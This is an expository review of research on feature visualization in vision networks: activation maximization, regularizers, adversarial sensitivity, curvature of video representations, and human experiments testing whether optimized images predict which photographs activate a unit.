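An angle of 0° means the activations keep changing in the same direction, so the next frame's activations are easy to predict. In a layer with many units, the angle is about 90° if successive changes are in unrelated directions. If the activations for each frame were unrelated to those for the frame before, the angle would be about 120°, because each change would partly undo the last. For a single unit, the angle is 0° while its activation keeps rising or keeps falling, and 180° when it reverses.

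Curvature depends only on directions, so it does not measure the size of a swing. For example, a steep linear layer maps a straight path to another straight path, however large the steps are. But curvature can show whether activations change erratically, which a Lipschitz constant cannot.

Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, measured how much the path of neural responses curves over the course of a video. They recorded up to a few dozen neurons at a time in the first visual area of the cortex in anesthetized macaques, showing the frames in random order and then putting the responses back in the order of the video. For natural videos, the path of the responses was straighter than the path of the pixel values, by a median of 9.9°. For artificial videos that faded from the first frame to the last, it was more curved, by a median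 of 24.4°. They had previously found a similar straightening of natural videos in human perception.

A fade is a straight line in pixel space, but its middle frames are double exposures that rarely occur in nature. The result suggests that these neurons change more predictably along natural sequences than along artificial ones. Something similar may hold for artificial networks. According to *Improving Temporal Consistency and Fidelity at Inference-time in Perceptual Video Restoration* (2025), Internò and colleagues could detect AI-generated videos because such videos follow more curved paths than real ones.

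Yet ordinary classifiers tend to make the paths of natural videos more curved. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026) tested many networks, all from 2022 or earlier, on the 12 natural videos of 11 frames each from Hénaff and colleagues' experiments on human perception. In the layer before the class scores, ordinary convolutional networks and vision transformers produced more curved paths than those of the pixel values. Adversarially trained classifiers produced straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and most produced straighter paths than those of the pixel values.

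Resistance to attack alone does not explain this. A network with a fixed first stage modeled on the visual cortex was also harder to attack than a standard one, but its later layers curved the paths strongly. Adversarially trained networks that divide an image into labeled regions did not straighten videos either. Their output has to follow every movement, so a steady representation would be less useful.

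On a larger set of videos, the probability assigned to the correct class also varied less from frame to frame for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one. This may be partly because robust networks tend to be less confident, which leaves less room for the probability to vary. Together with Shankar and colleagues' results, this suggests that adversarial training makes responses to natural changes more regular but prevents only some of the errors.

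The problem may persist in newer networks. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an average curvature of 103° for DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer that learned from unlabeled images, over the first 50 frames of videos from the DAVIS collection. An angle above 90° means that successive steps tend to partly cancel, so many of DINOv2's activations probably go back and forth from frame to frame. Some of this may come from the videos, since pixel values can also follow a jagged path. CroBo, a network that Lee and colleagues trained to summarize what is where in a scene, averaged 75° on the same videos.

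*Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (2024) trains for straightness directly, using artificial videos in which a still image changes at a constant rate. It compares this with the more common method of training for invariance, where the representation should stay the same when an object moves. A straight representation may change a great deal, as long as it changes steadily, and that can be enough to make a unit predictable.

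### On and off the set of natural images

Fades are unnatural because they leave the thin, probably curved part of pixel space that natural images fill. At any photograph, a unit's gradient can therefore be split into a part that points along this set, $g_{\text{on}}$, and a part that points out of it, $g_{\text{off}}$. For a small change of length $\varepsilon$, the largest swings are about

$$\varepsilon\|g_{\text{on}}\|\ \text{ within the set,}\qquad \varepsilon\sqrt{\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2+\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}\ \text{ without restriction.}$$

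If $g_{\text{off}}$ is ten times as long as $g_{\text{on}}$, an attack is about ten times as effective as any natural change of the same length, and almost all of the perturbation points out of the set.

This explanation fits Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries. It also fits the robust network's modest advantage on video frames, since reducing $g_{\text{off}}$ would stop attacks but have little effect on how much units' responses change between real photographs.

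But adversarial examples also exist among natural images. Shankar and colleagues point out that their measure is the usual test of adversarial robustness, except that it searches similar video frames instead of all the images within a given pixel distance. The frames are unaltered, so they are natural images. Picking the worst of about 20 was enough to cause many errors, and searching more frames could only find more errors.

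The directions that lead out of the set may also carry real information. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) divided the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 components left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on the rest still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A network trained on only the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02% of the variance, reached 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on only the first 16 components, which contain 72% of the variance, gave just 43%.

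A network that uses these faint patterns is therefore responding to something that distinguishes real photographs, as the non-robust features account predicts. Principal components only roughly approximate the directions that lead out of the set of natural images, because they are the same for every image, while the set probably curves. A particular photograph could still change naturally along a direction in which images vary little overall.

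Attacks can exploit these patterns so easily because each one varies little across natural images. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, a typical image differs from the average by about 0.16, in Euclidean norm, along the last 1,024 components taken together. Prach and Lampert usually allowed slightly smaller perturbations, of 36/255, or 0.14. But the natural variation is spread over 1,024 directions, about 0.005 in each if it is spread evenly, whereas an attacker can put the whole 0.14 into one. This would move a linear unit that responds only to that direction by about 29 times its usual variation across photographs. The unit responds to a real pattern, but ordinary photographs contain far less of it than the attacked image does.

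## Is an optimized input itself an adversarial example?

Activation maximization can end up exaggerating the same faint patterns as an attack, because both follow the gradient of the unit's activation. A targeted attack on a unit starts from a photograph $x_0$ and repeats the step

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\eta\,\nabla f(x_t)\big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves the image back to the nearest one within the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$. Without $\Pi_\varepsilon$, and with noise as the starting image, this is activation maximization without a regularizer.

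For a linear unit, the two procedures produce the same pattern. Suppose an attacker starts from a uniformly mid-gray image and may change each pixel value by up to 0.5, enough to reach any image. The best attack then produces the optimized input, with every pixel value at 0 or 1. With a limit of 4/255, the attacker adds the same pattern at about 1/32 of the strength. In the earlier example with 150,528 random weights, the activation typically varies by only about 0.2 between photographs, but the faint pattern raises it by 4.9 and the full-strength pattern by 155.

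### Starting from noise or from a photograph

Something similar happens in real networks. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that was optimized from noise to maximize CaffeNet's "bell pepper" score. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. Such images are often called fooling examples. If the optimization starts from a photograph instead, it easily produces an adversarial example. A fooling example relies on the same sensitivity, but it isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense because it isn't close to any photograph.

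*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) traces part of the noise to subsampling, which also makes networks unstable when a photograph shifts by one pixel. Each subsampling layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and the optimization copies that pattern into the image. Running the optimization longer usually reveals some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates.

The way an attacker measures distance also matters. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts activation maximization from a photograph and penalizes departures from it:

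$$\max_x\ f(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\big\|\phi_k(\tau(x))-\phi_k(\tau(x_0))\big\|_2.$$

Here $\phi_k$ gives the activations of layer $k$, and $\tau$ applies the same random crop and noise to both images. For the same starting photograph and unit gradient, a penalty on distance in pixel values produces a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, much like an adversarial attack. A penalty on distance in the activations of an early layer produces visible changes, mostly in the parts of the photograph that already drive the unit. This is probably because early layers detect edges and amplify faint noise, so the second penalty is large for such noise.

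An optimized image can be readable and still mislead. When the procedure altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the "school bus" score, it added bus-like details, although the original photograph strongly suppresses that score. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana.

### What each regularizer removes

The simplest regularizer penalizes extreme pixel values by shrinking the image slightly toward an average at every step. It removes glaring colors but little of the fine noise.

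Frequency penalties target that noise. Some penalize differences between neighboring pixels (total variation), and others blur the image after each step. Both methods also suppress real edges and textures, which is a serious drawback for a unit like channel 143, because fur is a fine texture. Olah and colleagues explain that if the gradient is blurred instead of the image, fine patterns build up more slowly but can still form if the gradient keeps reinforcing them.

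Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale remove patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the network's sampling grid. These older regularizers are still in use. *SALVE* combines random transformations with total variation and a penalty on large pixel values. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualizes directions in a layer's activations instead of single units. It uses random transformations because plain optimization often produced artifacts like those in adversarial examples.

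All of these methods mainly correct local details. An optimized input for "bell pepper" may still show pieces of pepper scattered across the image instead of one whole pepper. A learned image prior can correct the overall arrangement too. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator network $G$ that turns a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The optimization then changes the code instead of the pixels:

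$$h^*=\arg\max_h\ \big[f(G(h))-R(h)\big].$$

This rules out every image that the generator can't draw, including most noise.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, looked for a constraint that needs no generator. They had noticed that optimized inputs for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs, even with earlier regularizers. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which gives its position. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases $\varphi$:

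$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big),$$

where $\mathcal F^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image. They chose the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Excess fine detail can't build up, since the strength of every wave stays at its natural level. Fixing all the magnitudes also fixes the Euclidean length of the image, so this is a much stricter version of the constraint that Erhan and colleagues used.

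### How much of the picture comes from the regularizer?

The more a regularizer shapes the image, the less we can learn from the image about which inputs would activate the unit most without it. MACO, for example, takes the magnitude of each wave in the image from photographs and optimizes only the phases. A linear unit's activation is then highest when every wave has the same phase as the corresponding wave in the unit's weights. Two linear units whose weights have the same phases therefore get the same optimized input, even if one responds mainly to fine texture and the other to broad shapes.

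A regularizer is in effect a rough model of which images are likely. As *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, maximizing $f(x)-R(x)$ gives the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{f(x)}e^{-R(x)}$, which mixes the unit's preferences with those of the regularizer. For a linear unit with weights $w$, suppose that photographs follow a Gaussian distribution with average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and that the regularizer matches this distribution exactly. The optimized input is then

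$$x^*=\mu+\Sigma w.$$

Now suppose that photographs vary with a standard deviation of 1 along direction A and 0.01 along direction B, and that the unit has a weight of 1 on A and 10 on B. With a fixed length and no regularizer, the difference between the optimized input and the average image is ten parts B to one part A. With the regularizer, it is a thousand parts A to one part B. The regularized input better reflects how the unit responds to photographs, where A causes ten times as much variation in the activation as B. But it doesn't show that a small change along B changes the activation ten times as much as an equal change along A, so an attacker would use B.

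Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off by removing parts of their method one after another. They maximized the class scores of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The table gives two measures of distance from photographs. The first uses the network's own intermediate layers, and the second, the FID, uses a separate network. Lower values mean more natural images.

| Method | Distance in the network's layers | FID | Class score |
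|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, with random crops and noise | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| MACO, noise only | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| MACO, neither | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Earlier Fourier method, with random transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Earlier Fourier method, without them | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Within each method, less regularization gave a higher score and a less natural image. But the full version of MACO gave both more natural images and higher scores than the earlier method with random transformations. Fel and colleagues warn that an informative picture may have to look unnatural, for example if the network relies on a pattern unrelated to the object.

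Extra guidance can even change what a picture shows while barely changing the activation. *A Distributional View* demonstrates this with one feature of DINOv3, a recent vision network. It keeps the feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while making the images match a fixed text prompt more and more closely, as judged by CLIP, a network that compares images with text. As the match score rose from 4 to 41, the images came to show quite different things. When very different images excite a feature almost equally, the added guidance therefore determines which of them a viewer sees.

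A strong prior doesn't always hide what a network has learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs with swapped color channels, then optimized inputs for it using a generator trained on normal photographs. The optimized images still showed the swapped colors. They used the same generator to search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the resulting images showed branches without birds. When they removed the bird from a real photograph, the captioning network still described a bird.

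### Activations that no photograph reaches

Optimized inputs usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, though the gap is smaller in the robust network that Geirhos and colleagues tested. When nothing limits the optimization, the optimized input for the linear unit with random weights produces an activation about 775 standard deviations above that for a gray image.

A regularizer that models photographs well may not solve this problem, because the most probable single image can be very atypical. Under a Gaussian model, the most probable image is the average photograph, which is a featureless blur. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, a typical color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels lies at a Euclidean distance of about 78 from that average. *A Distributional View* argues that this is why optimization tends to find "super-stimuli", which are images that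 produce extreme activations but don't represent the photographs a unit responds to.

An extreme activation may depend on parts of the network that photographs hardly use, as in the networks that Geirhos and colleagues manipulated. They also tested directly whether ordinary networks have a similar problem.

### Do optimized inputs activate the same units as photographs?

If an optimized input for "cat" shows how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in GoogLeNet. They chose class outputs because it is clear which photographs should activate each one. They made ten optimized inputs for each of ten randomly chosen classes and compared them with ImageNet validation photographs that the network had classified correctly.

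For each pair of images, they calculated the Spearman correlation $\rho_k$ between the two sets of activations in layer $k$. This measure is 1 if the activations have the same order from weakest to strongest, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the average correlation:

$$s_k=\frac{\rho_k(\text{optimized input, photograph of its class})-\rho_k(\text{photographs, different classes})}{\rho_k(\text{photographs, same class})-\rho_k(\text{photographs, different classes})}.$$

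A value of 1 means optimized inputs resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other. A value of 0 means optimized inputs resemble photographs of their class no more closely than photographs of different classes resemble each other. Comparing every pair in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers compared a sample of the pairs.

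The similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result. Some rise near the end was expected, because the optimization directly maximizes a class score, which the last layers determine. The low values in the middle layers are more troubling, because Olah and colleagues describe units there as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these optimized inputs don't explain how the network processes photographs.

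That conclusion is a little too strong. The correlations compare activations position by position, so an image with several dog faces scattered across it could score poorly even if it activates the right channels. The results also cover only class outputs in one network, with one visualization method, so they don't show how the optimized input for a hidden unit such as channel 143 would score.

A reviewer asked whether optimized inputs fail only because they are unfamiliar to the network. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for networks, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class produced much more similar activations than an optimized input and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers.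 The researchers concluded that either unfamiliarity plays no role, or optimized inputs are much further from ImageNet photographs than NINCO is.

The second possibility seems quite likely to me. NINCO's images are photographs, and a small classifier could tell optimized inputs from photographs with over 99% accuracy. The new baselines also compare unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the original test compares an optimized input with a familiar photograph. A fairer control would pair ordinary photographs with drawings or other pictures of the same class that are as unusual as the optimized inputs. But even if unfamiliarity is the whole explanation, anyone trying to predict responses to photographs still has the same problem.

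*Feature Accentuation* reports that its images pass a version of this check, with activations that matched those of photographs of the class more closely than the photographs matched each other. This is partly because the method penalizes departures from a photograph's activations in an intermediate layer. Without this penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the activations moved away from those of photographs. An image that passes the check can still mislead viewers about what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass but whose optimized input shows a realistic cow standing on grass.

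### Newer methods that stay close to photographs

Several recent methods no longer maximize a unit's activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts with random photographs of the class for a class output, or with the image patches that most activate a hidden unit. It then optimizes an image so that the activations of each channel in certain earlier layers are distributed much as they are for these real images. For hidden units, it also weights each activation by its contribution to the unit, so that grass in the background of animal photographs, for example, counts for little.

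In tests on class outputs of a ResNet-50, the network assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's images, but only 29% of MACO's and 21% of those from the earlier Fourier method, although the latter two methods also maximize that class's score. One reason for the low figures is that raising one class's score can raise others even more, as Nguyen and colleagues observed for similar animals such as the hartebeest and the impala. CLIP, which wasn't used to make the images, recognized the class in 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. But VITAL begins with photographs that already represent the class or activate the unit, so it is less likely to reveal that the class output or unit responds to something those photographs don't show.

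*A Distributional View* uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Its method, EnergyDPS, adds the gradient of the feature's activation at each step and aims to draw images from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)},$$

where $p$ is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the feature's influence. For a linear unit and Gaussian photographs, these images center on $\mu+\beta\Sigma w$, in line with the earlier formula, but they keep the natural variety of photographs instead of collapsing to a single peak.

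The comparison covered 100 features of DINOv3, with each method tuned to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most. This avoids the extreme activations of ordinary optimized inputs. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.9 and MACO 1.9. These ratings measure how readable the images are, and a readable image could still lead to a wrong prediction.

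*DEXTER* (2025) also uses a diffusion model but optimizes the text prompt so that the resulting image activates the chosen units. *A Distributional View* objects that a prompt can steer the image only toward what words can describe, while many hidden features respond to patterns that are hard to describe.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid using the unit's gradient. They train a network to arrange CLIP's descriptions of photographs into two clusters, one for high and one for low activation. To make a preferred image, they move a photograph's description toward the high cluster and use a diffusion model to generate an image from the result. They developed the method mainly for regions of the human visual cortex, where it raised the predicted response more than an earlier diffusion method in three of seven regions and less in three others. A steep gradient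 can't pull such an image toward noise. But because the method learns only from photographs and the responses to them, it can't easily separate the cause of a response from what usually accompanies it, such as a bird from its branch.

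## How well do optimized inputs predict responses to natural images, and does smoother training help?

Newer methods make more readable images, but a readable image supports step 4 of the inference only if it lets a viewer tell which photographs activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to test this for units in the middle of a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

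### Choosing between two photographs

The experiment used GoogLeNet and averaged each channel's activation over all positions. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs and chose the one they thought activated a given channel more strongly. The screen also showed reference images, usually nine that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These were either optimized inputs, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or other photographs. For channel 143, a participant might see nine furry textures and have to choose between a spaniel and a truck.

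The first experiment had ten participants who were familiar with convolutional networks. It covered 45 channels and included trials without any reference images. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, covered 80 channels, and varied the number of reference images. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Experiment | Reference images | Optimized inputs | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
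| Second | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 1 strong | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, participants in the first experiment were close to chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation}).$$

By this measure, optimized inputs helped participants by about 32 percentage points in the first experiment, and photographs by about 42. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster. Laypeople did about as well as experts.

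The last row of the table is closest to the inference in steps 1 to 4, which starts from a single image that activates the unit strongly. In that row, an optimized input raised accuracy only 14 points above guessing. The weakly activating references evidently helped a lot when available, and some participants said they used these references to rule out one of the two photographs.

Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated the channel, then paired one of the bottom 20 with one ranked between 91st and 110th from the top. The results therefore show that optimized inputs help people tell extreme photographs apart, but not that they help with ordinary ones.

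Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because they come from the same extreme group as the photograph participants must pick. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer if the aim is prediction, but someone who has seen nine photographs of birds on branches can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

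The optimized inputs also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization once activations reached the level produced by the photographs, the images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features. This method therefore produces readable images only at activations far above those of real photographs.

### Covering part of a photograph

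Olah and colleagues had hoped that optimized inputs would separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. If they do, people who have seen them should be able to predict how the unit's activation changes when part of a photograph is hidden. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 18 GoogLeNet channels.

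Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered by a uniform color. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. They saw either nine strongly activating reference images or none.

Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions, and each completed 18 main trials.

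| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized inputs | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimized inputs | 66–67% |

The blurred photographs were sharp only in the patch that mattered most for the channel. Participants were significantly less accurate without references than in the other conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other. The two lead authors also did every trial to set a rough upper limit, and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

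People without references still beat chance, probably because they guessed that the main object mattered. Always choosing the copy that hides less of that object was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area. People shown optimized inputs scored seven points higher than people without references and four points higher than either rule.

This is fairly strong evidence against optimized inputs having a special advantage in showing what causes a channel to activate, at least for this method and these channels. It is weaker evidence that they show nothing about those causes, because a square of that size covers about 16% of a 224 by 224 image and can hide several features at once. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, and in some pairs the difference was small.

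### Why people can succeed despite the theorems

Geirhos and colleagues' theorems rule out reliable prediction from the two extreme images for almost every class of functions, yet participants chose correctly in 82% of trials. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the task in the experiment was easier than the one in the theorems. Participants compared two photographs chosen for their extreme activations, so they never had to predict an activation in between.

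The early and late ramps show how much easier it is to pick which of two images activates a unit more than to predict the activation itself. No rule can predict the midpoint activation for both ramps. But an image 10% of the way from the minimizing to the maximizing image gets 20% of the activation range on the early ramp and 0% on the late ramp, while an image 90% of the way gets 100% and 80%. A person who picks the image closer to the maximizing one is therefore right on both ramps, without knowing which ramp the unit follows.

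Some comparisons are harder. The two-pixel units $f_1=0.9a+0.1b$ and $f_2=0.1a+0.9b$ rank $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in opposite order, so anyone who gives the same answer for both units is wrong about one of them. But both units rank $(0.9,0.9)$ above $(0.1,0.1)$, and pairs of extreme photographs are more likely to resemble this second pair.

The other part of the explanation is which units training produces. For every unit that people read correctly, the theorems allow another that would mislead them, but training need not produce both kinds equally often. In the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues manipulated, the optimized inputs were nearly identical across units, so they couldn't have helped anyone tell the units apart. The human results suggest that such units are not typical of GoogLeNet, and the theorems can't provide that kind of evidence about ordinary training.

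Some units seem to mislead people, or at least confuse them. For one channel in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, only four of ten participants answered correctly with optimized inputs, compared with nine with photographs. For another channel, it was the other way round. Ten answers are too few to show that a channel is misleading, but optimized inputs and photographs evidently fail on different channels.

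### Recognizable pictures from robust networks

If small Lipschitz constants make optimized inputs more informative, inputs optimized for robust networks should be the most informative. They do look better. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, applied activation maximization to single components of a network's representation. In ordinary networks, they easily found images that produced high activations, but these tended to look meaningless and often resembled the starting image. The images they optimized for robust networks contained easily recognizable features.

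The same features appeared in the test photographs that activated each component most, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of the optimization. But the comparison was made by eye and covered only those photographs, so it doesn't measure how well anyone could predict a component's activation for a new photograph.

Adversarial training that takes less computation can also produce this improvement. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compares networks adversarially trained on Restricted ImageNet with one-step and seven-step attacks. Images optimized for both networks showed distinct, recognizable patterns, though the one-step network's were slightly less complex. The ordinary network's images looked like noise.

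One explanation comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who describe robustness as a prior on what a network learns, because a robust network can't rely on non-robust features and has to use patterns closer to those that people see.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023) argue in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the gradients of robust networks look meaningful because these networks are more robust to changes that lead out of the set of natural images than to changes within it. In the earlier notation, $g_{\text{off}}$ is small compared with $g_{\text{on}}$, so following the gradient changes a photograph, at least at first, in roughly the ways that real photographs differ from each other.

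They confirmed this pattern in networks trained with gradient penalties, random noise or PGD attacks. They measured how meaningful a gradient is by its similarity to the gradients of generative models, which learn what natural images look like. Networks that were more robust outside the set of natural images tended to score higher.

But why would a penalty that treats all directions equally have such an unequal effect? A linear unit gives a simple answer. Take the unit from the discussion of regularizers, with weights of 1 on direction A and 10 on direction B, along which photographs have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Now train a second unit to reproduce its activations on photographs, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. If $v_i$ is the variance of photographs along direction $i$, the best new weights are

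$$w_i'=\frac{v_i}{v_i+\lambda}\,w_i.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the weight on A falls only from 1 to 0.99, but the weight on B falls from 10 to 0.099. The gradient becomes ten times shorter, and its mix changes from ten parts B and one part A to ten parts A and one part B. The optimized input's mix changes in the same way, while its distance from the average image stays fixed. If B is a faint, noise-like pattern and A is a visible one, the picture changes from noise to something recognizable.

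Smoother training makes the picture in this example much easier to read, yet the two units respond to photographs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.995. The pictures therefore exaggerate the difference between the units. A much larger penalty would also flatten the response along A, and the unit would lose information about the photographs. Srinivas and Bordt describe a similar regime in real networks and call it excessive robustness.

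Robust training of a deep network does more than shrink weights, and it can change which features the units learn. So the example shows only that a clear image doesn't require a large change in a unit's behavior. It doesn't show that robust and ordinary units behave alike.

### Do clearer pictures lead to better predictions?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks, including a robust ResNet-50, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They used the task with two extreme photographs and 18 reference images. For each network, they tested about 84 randomly chosen units, and around 30 people judged each unit. At least 63 people completed the task for each network and kind of reference. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

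With optimized inputs as references, people predicted the responses of units in the robust ResNet-50 substantially and significantly better than those of units in the ordinary one. This comparison is the most direct evidence that smoother training helps. The robust network also scored higher than every other network tested with optimized inputs except GoogLeNet. The vision transformers were left out of this part because there was no satisfactory way to make optimized inputs for them.

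It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from smoothness itself. The optimization included a term that makes the reference images differ from each other. For each unit, this term was set as high as possible while the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. Photographs and optimized inputs have more similar activations in robust networks, so this rule may have produced less varied images there. The robust network's reference images could then differ from the others in variety as well as clarity.

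GoogLeNet's score shows that robust training isn't necessary for optimized inputs to be useful. This score, too, may partly reflect the method, which researchers had developed mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues also took GoogLeNet's units only from the last layer of each block, while sampling the other convolutional networks more widely.

Photographs were far more helpful than optimized inputs for every network, including the robust one. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks, and most differences between them were not significant. So the robust network's advantage seems to come mainly from its optimized inputs, as in the example with directions A and B, rather than from having units that are easier to understand by any method.

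The most serious limitation is again the choice of photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained on images with captions, using less extreme pairs. The strongly activating images came from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and the weakly activating ones were correspondingly less extreme. Accuracy fell close to chance with optimized inputs as references, and it also fell sharply with photographs as references.

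A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. If people can't recognize even such a photograph from the optimized inputs, the inference in step 4 fails for nearly all the photographs a researcher would want to predict responses to. The drop doesn't seem to come from the unit behaving differently at the extremes, because the activations formed a single distribution with a smooth tail. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't run the harder test on the robust network, so their results don't show whether its advantage would hold there.

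Several findings show that an optimized input can look meaningful without being much more useful for predicting a channel's responses. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, nine channels were hand-picked because their optimized inputs looked easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not significant when they were shown optimized inputs. An analysis that pooled both kinds of reference found a small effect.

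People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had predicted a unit's response correctly when the references were optimized inputs. More confident answers were more often right for at most two of the nine networks, compared with almost all of them when the references were photographs.

### Steadier gradients and human accuracy

Robust training changes both the size of the gradient and how steady it is, so comparing networks can't separate the two. Geirhos and colleagues looked at steadiness alone by comparing 84 units within GoogLeNet, using the human scores that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected with optimized inputs.

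For each unit, they started activation maximization from the 20 photographs that activated it most and ran 512 steps. At each step $j$, they scaled the gradient to length 1, giving $\hat g_j$, and measured the angle to the next one:

$$a_j=\arccos(\hat g_j\cdot\hat g_{j+1}).$$

An exactly linear unit would have an angle of zero throughout, however steep it was, so the angle measures local linearity rather than the local Lipschitz constant.

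Units with smaller angles at the start of the path had higher human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 ($p=0.001$). Including later steps weakened the correlation. A second measure, covering the whole path, was each image's distance from the straight line between the original photograph and the final image, divided by the line's length. This measure had almost no relation to human accuracy (a correlation of 0.02, $p=0.86$).

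The two results may differ because the first few steps stay close to real photographs and so reflect how the unit behaves there. Most of the path runs through images unlike any photograph, where the steadiness of the gradient matters less for predicting responses to photographs. This explanation is a guess, and the result itself is not very firm. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in ranks. Geirhos and colleagues also examined many path lengths, which raises the chance of finding a significant result for some of them, and they call the evidence very preliminary.

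The correlation also doesn't show that steadiness causes the better scores. A unit that responds to a simple color or texture could have a steady gradient and also be easy for people to recognize. The linear unit with random weights has a perfectly steady gradient, yet its optimized input is almost useless to a viewer. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training networks to be more linear and then testing whether people understand them better, which would test whether steadiness is the cause.

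### Replacing the participants

Human experiments are too expensive to repeat for every unit of every network. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to match human judgments. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity of a photograph $q$ to a set of reference images $E$. With strongly activating references $E^+$ and weakly activating ones $E^-$, the automated score for a strong photograph $q^+$ and a weak one $q^-$ is

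$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The score is high if the strong photograph looks more like the strong references and the weak photograph looks more like the weak references. Averaged over 20 pairs per unit, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores. The highest correlation to be expected was about 0.82, because the human scores are noisy.

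They also used the score to predict which previously untested units of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest. New participants found the predicted easy units easier than random units, and the predicted hard ones harder.

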